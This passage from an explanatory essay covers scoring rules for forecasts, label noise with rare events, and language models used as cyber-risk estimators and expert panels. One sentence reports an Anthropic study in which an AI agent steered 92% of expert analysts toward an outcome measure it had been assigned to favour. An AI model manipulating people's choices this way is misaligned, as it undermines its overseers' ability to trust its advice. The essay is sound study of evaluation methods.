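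LeWiDi scored predicted rating distributions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted shares must move along the scale to match the observed ones. On a one-dimensional scale, it equals the sum, over every point on the scale, of the absolute gap between the predicted and observed shares of ratings above that point. Each gap behaves like the absolute distance for a yes-or-no vote. An annotator has a 20% chance of rating this text above 0, and the best prediction for that share is 20%. The chances of a rating above 1, 2 and 3 are 12%, 8% and 4%, but the best prediction for each of those shares is 0.

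| Score | Best report | Average severity it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gaps, as in the CRPS | 80%, 8%, 4%, 4%, 4% for ratings 0 to 4 | 0.44 |
| Wasserstein distance | 80%, 20%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 |
| Absolute distance for each annotator's rating | 0 for every annotator | 0 |
| Squared error for the average rating | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The forecast with the lowest expected Wasserstein distance includes no ratings above 1, although there is a 47% chance that at least one of the five annotators gives a 2 or more. Squaring the gaps prevents this and still takes the order of the ratings into account, which was LeWiDi's reason for adopting the Wasserstein distance. Squared error is also easier to use here than for bank losses, because no error can exceed 4 and a single extreme rating therefore cannot dominate the average.

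All of these scores treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but a rating of 4 may stand for something many times worse. An evaluator can fix this by assigning a harm value to each rating before scoring. With values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 for the five ratings, the text has an expected harm of 1.8, and the 4% chance of the top rating accounts for two thirds of it. The system has to predict the harm value directly, scored with squared error, because converting its predicted average rating to a harm value afterwards would give about 0.44.

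### Mistakes in the record

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes rather than differences of opinion. The inference dataset in LeWiDi comes from a project designed to separate the two. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. In the second, they judged whether each label and explanation was valid. LeWiDi used only the first round, so teams got credit for predicting annotators' mistakes.

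Mistakes matter most when the event is rare. Suppose reviewers decide whether an incident occurred, and 2% of their verdicts are wrong at random in either direction. An event with a true risk of 1% will then appear in the record with probability

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.96%.

If the true risk of harm is 1% but annotators record harm in 2.96% of cases, any strictly proper score makes 2.96% the best report, even though two thirds of the recorded harms never happened. A system that reported 4% would score better than one that reported the true 1%.

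| True risk | Best report with 2% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 2.96% |
| 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 0% | 2.00% |

The noise almost erases the difference between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and no risk. An evaluator who knows that reviewers are wrong 2% of the time can recover the true risk by subtracting 0.02 from the reported risk and dividing by 0.96. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed error rate. If reviewers were actually wrong 2.5% of the time, it would turn a true risk of 1% into an estimate of about 1.5%. If they were wrong 1.5% of the time, the estimate would be about 0.5%.

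When events are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate far more than misses do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and an AI grader misses a fifth of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good replies. The grader will record about 108 cases, of which 100 are false. Removing the misses would raise the count to 110, while halving the false alarms would lower it to 58. A second model that misbehaves twice as often would have about 116 recorded cases, so the grader could hardly distinguish the two models.

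In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, so an error that affected both would not show up in the score. A developer can remove most false alarms with little work by having people recheck the flagged replies, which are about 108 in every 100,000. Finding the misses takes more work because they are among the unflagged replies, which are far more numerous.

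### Outcomes that earlier decisions changed

A record can be free of mistakes and still show the wrong quantity. Suppose a child-welfare agency receives reports about a group of children. If it took no action, 30% would be reported again, and if it provided services, 10% would. The agency helped 80% of them, so the record shows

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

A model trained on this record with any proper score should report 14%, but a screener deciding whether to close a case needs the 30% figure. Using the 14% would lead the agency to stop helping the children it had helped most.

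Data scientists increasingly ask language models to build such predictors. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether the models' code accounts for the problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a task, a list of variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. Correct code either trains the predictor only on people who received no intervention or reweights those people to represent everyone. Both methods assume the data contain every factor that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes. The table shows how often the code was correct when the prompt gave no hint.

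| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the prompt named the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the responses were correct. The newer models nearly always answered correctly when given only a plain description of the intervention and the intended use. They seem able to solve the problem but do not reliably check for it.

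Reading a model's explanation is not a sufficient check. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the effect of past decisions on the outcomes was acknowledged in the text but not corrected for in the code. Human analysts may not catch the error either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

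No scoring rule can detect this kind of error, because the score compares the forecast with the same record. The only protection is to define the event precisely, including how people will respond. For example, "the chance that this user causes harm" means something different if the developer bans suspicious accounts than if it does nothing.

### People like forecasts that are sometimes exactly right

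People also in effect apply a scoring rule when they choose which forecasts to trust. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* describes 16 studies that Dietvorst ran on these preferences. The main finding is that laypeople become less sensitive to each extra unit of error as the error grows. For example, being off by 2 instead of 0 bothers them more than being off by 22 instead of 20. They therefore give up some average accuracy for a better chance of being exactly right.

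The paper illustrates this with a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, mostly high ones. The mean is 3.2, the median 4 and the most likely value 5. If the penalty is the error raised to a power below about 2/9, the best prediction is 5. Participants tended to predict near the most likely value, kept to values that could occur, and preferred predictive models built with this kind of penalty. Some of these preferences persisted when money was at stake.

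With a loss that is 0 with 90% probability and 100 with 10%, a penalty equal to the square root of the error gives an expected penalty of 1.0 for a report of 0 and 3.8 for a report of 10, the mean loss. Only the report of 0 is ever exactly right, and it is right 90% of the time. A developer who trained a forecasting system on users' ratings of its point forecasts could therefore teach it to ignore rare harms. Dietvorst studied mostly ordinary quantities, and people may well judge forecasts of disasters differently. Still, people's preference for exactly right forecasts is a reason to ask for probabilities of named events, because those questions leave less room to choose which statistic to report.

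An expert asked for a "best guess" of a risk may give the most likely value, and the person who receives it may treat it as the mean.

### Language models as cyber-risk experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks, such as a criminal group holding a small company's data to ransom. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The probability of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of completing each of several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

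They cite research showing that experts tend to report the most likely value and can do so more accurately than they can report other statistics, but call it statistically unsound to combine such values directly. They therefore also asked each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values and for confidence in that range, fitted a distribution to the answers, and drew random samples from it. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the fitted distribution has a mean of

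(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the fitted distribution for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 500 with a most likely value of 20, its mean is 98. Using the most likely value in the model instead of the mean would understate the expected number of attackers by a factor of almost five.

Nine human experts used a version of the Delphi method to estimate the risk factors for one scenario, the ransom attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other scenarios, with five prompts that each described a different kind of security expert.

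On the ransom scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Errors in the same direction compound when multiplied, so two quantities that are each 70% lower make the total about 11 times lower. Despite close agreement on most inputs, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times the language model's.

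The comparison also does not show who was right. Nobody observes how often attackers would succeed with an AI system of a given capability, so there are no outcomes to score the estimates against. The human experts were fallible too. One apparently overlooked the baseline without AI that the researchers had supplied and gave an estimate three times lower than it. Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions.

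### Scalable Delphi: checking the panel on questions with answers

Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) looked for questions that were close to the real ones but had known answers. They gave a panel of five language-model "experts" all but one of the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table shows the average absolute error of the panel's mean estimate, in percentage points.

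| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Simple average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels' estimates correlated strongly with results, at 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to −0.22 and −0.40. Most of the panels' skill therefore came from knowing which AI agents are strong, which is useful but different from knowing how many criminals will use them. The panellists' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, since they contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

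Lorenz and Fritz treat these tests as necessary conditions for a reliable estimator, and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence. Their results show why, since two human panels in an earlier study of malware development differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the first panel, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away. A developer who treated the second panel as correct would judge the models quite differently.

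Agreement among the AI panellists is even weaker evidence. Panellists with different expert descriptions running on the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 points apart on average, which narrowed to 0.5 points after discussion. When panellists had the same description but ran on different models, their estimates were 4.8 points apart before discussion and 4.4 after. A panel running on one model can reach consensus without getting closer to the truth, so the spread between models is a better sign of uncertainty.

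One disagreement arose because the question did not specify the statistic. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransom study by Murray and colleagues, whose briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an amount of $550,000 if it does. Four of the five AI panellists on each model started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. The intended quantity was the average among victims who pay. Using the panellists' answer in a risk model that multiplied by the 30% again would have understated the expected damage by more than two thirds. After Lorenz and Fritz spelled out the quantity, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

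The benchmark test has a milder version of the same fault, because it scores the panel's mean and the simple average by absolute error, which favours the median. This probably matters little for success rates that the panels can estimate to within about 6 points. It could matter more in *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which asked older language models to estimate 178 statistics from public datasets, such as the average funding of certain companies. Each model gave a full probability distribution, and *OPENESTIMATE* measured accuracy by the absolute error of the distribution's mean.

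For skewed quantities such as company valuations, models often chose a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If its standard deviation is 1 on the natural log scale, its mean is 1.65 times its median. A model with this belief could improve its expected accuracy by lowering every value by 39%, which would move the reported mean to the median of its actual belief. Renda and colleagues also report the CRPS, which covers the whole distribution and would penalize that shift. By CRPS, the best models' estimates were about as good as those from a random sample of five for companies, and clearly worse for salaries.

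### Multiplying estimates of separate steps

The mean and the median differ by a larger factor after estimates are multiplied. Suppose an attack needs three independent steps to succeed. For each step, an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the probability of success is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 50%. The median for each step is 1%, and the mean is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%. Multiplying the three medians gives 0.0001%, while multiplying the three means gives about 0.87%.

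| Method | Estimated chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Multiply the three medians | 0.0001% |
| Take the median of the attack's overall probability | 0.005% |
| Multiply the three means | 0.87% |
| Take the mean, if the three steps are all easy or all hard together | 5.0% |

Multiplying the means gives a number almost 9,000 times as high as multiplying the medians. Only the mean estimates how often such attacks should succeed. The median of the overall probability is 50 times as high as the product of the medians. A system trained or selected on absolute error would report 1% for each step, and its error on any single step would look modest.

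The last row shows that multiplying means can also be wrong. The steps are independent in that succeeding at one does not help with the next, but the analyst's uncertainty about them may have a common cause. If AI turns out to be good at hacking in general, all three steps become easy at once, and this possibility contributes nearly all of the 5%. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing every number in a simulated attack from the same expert, so that an expert who is pessimistic about one step remains pessimistic about the others.

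The same choice arises when combining a panel's estimates. If three of five experts say 1% and two say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 20.6%. Lorenz and Fritz use the median for skewed quantities. The median protects against an expert who has misread the question, like the one who overlooked the baseline, but it also discards a well-informed minority. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the right input for a risk model. Checking the experts' reasons before averaging is then a better protection against misreadings.

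In the ransom scenario, the mean of the human experts' total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, so a company that budgeted for a typical simulated year would set aside too little to cover its average loss.
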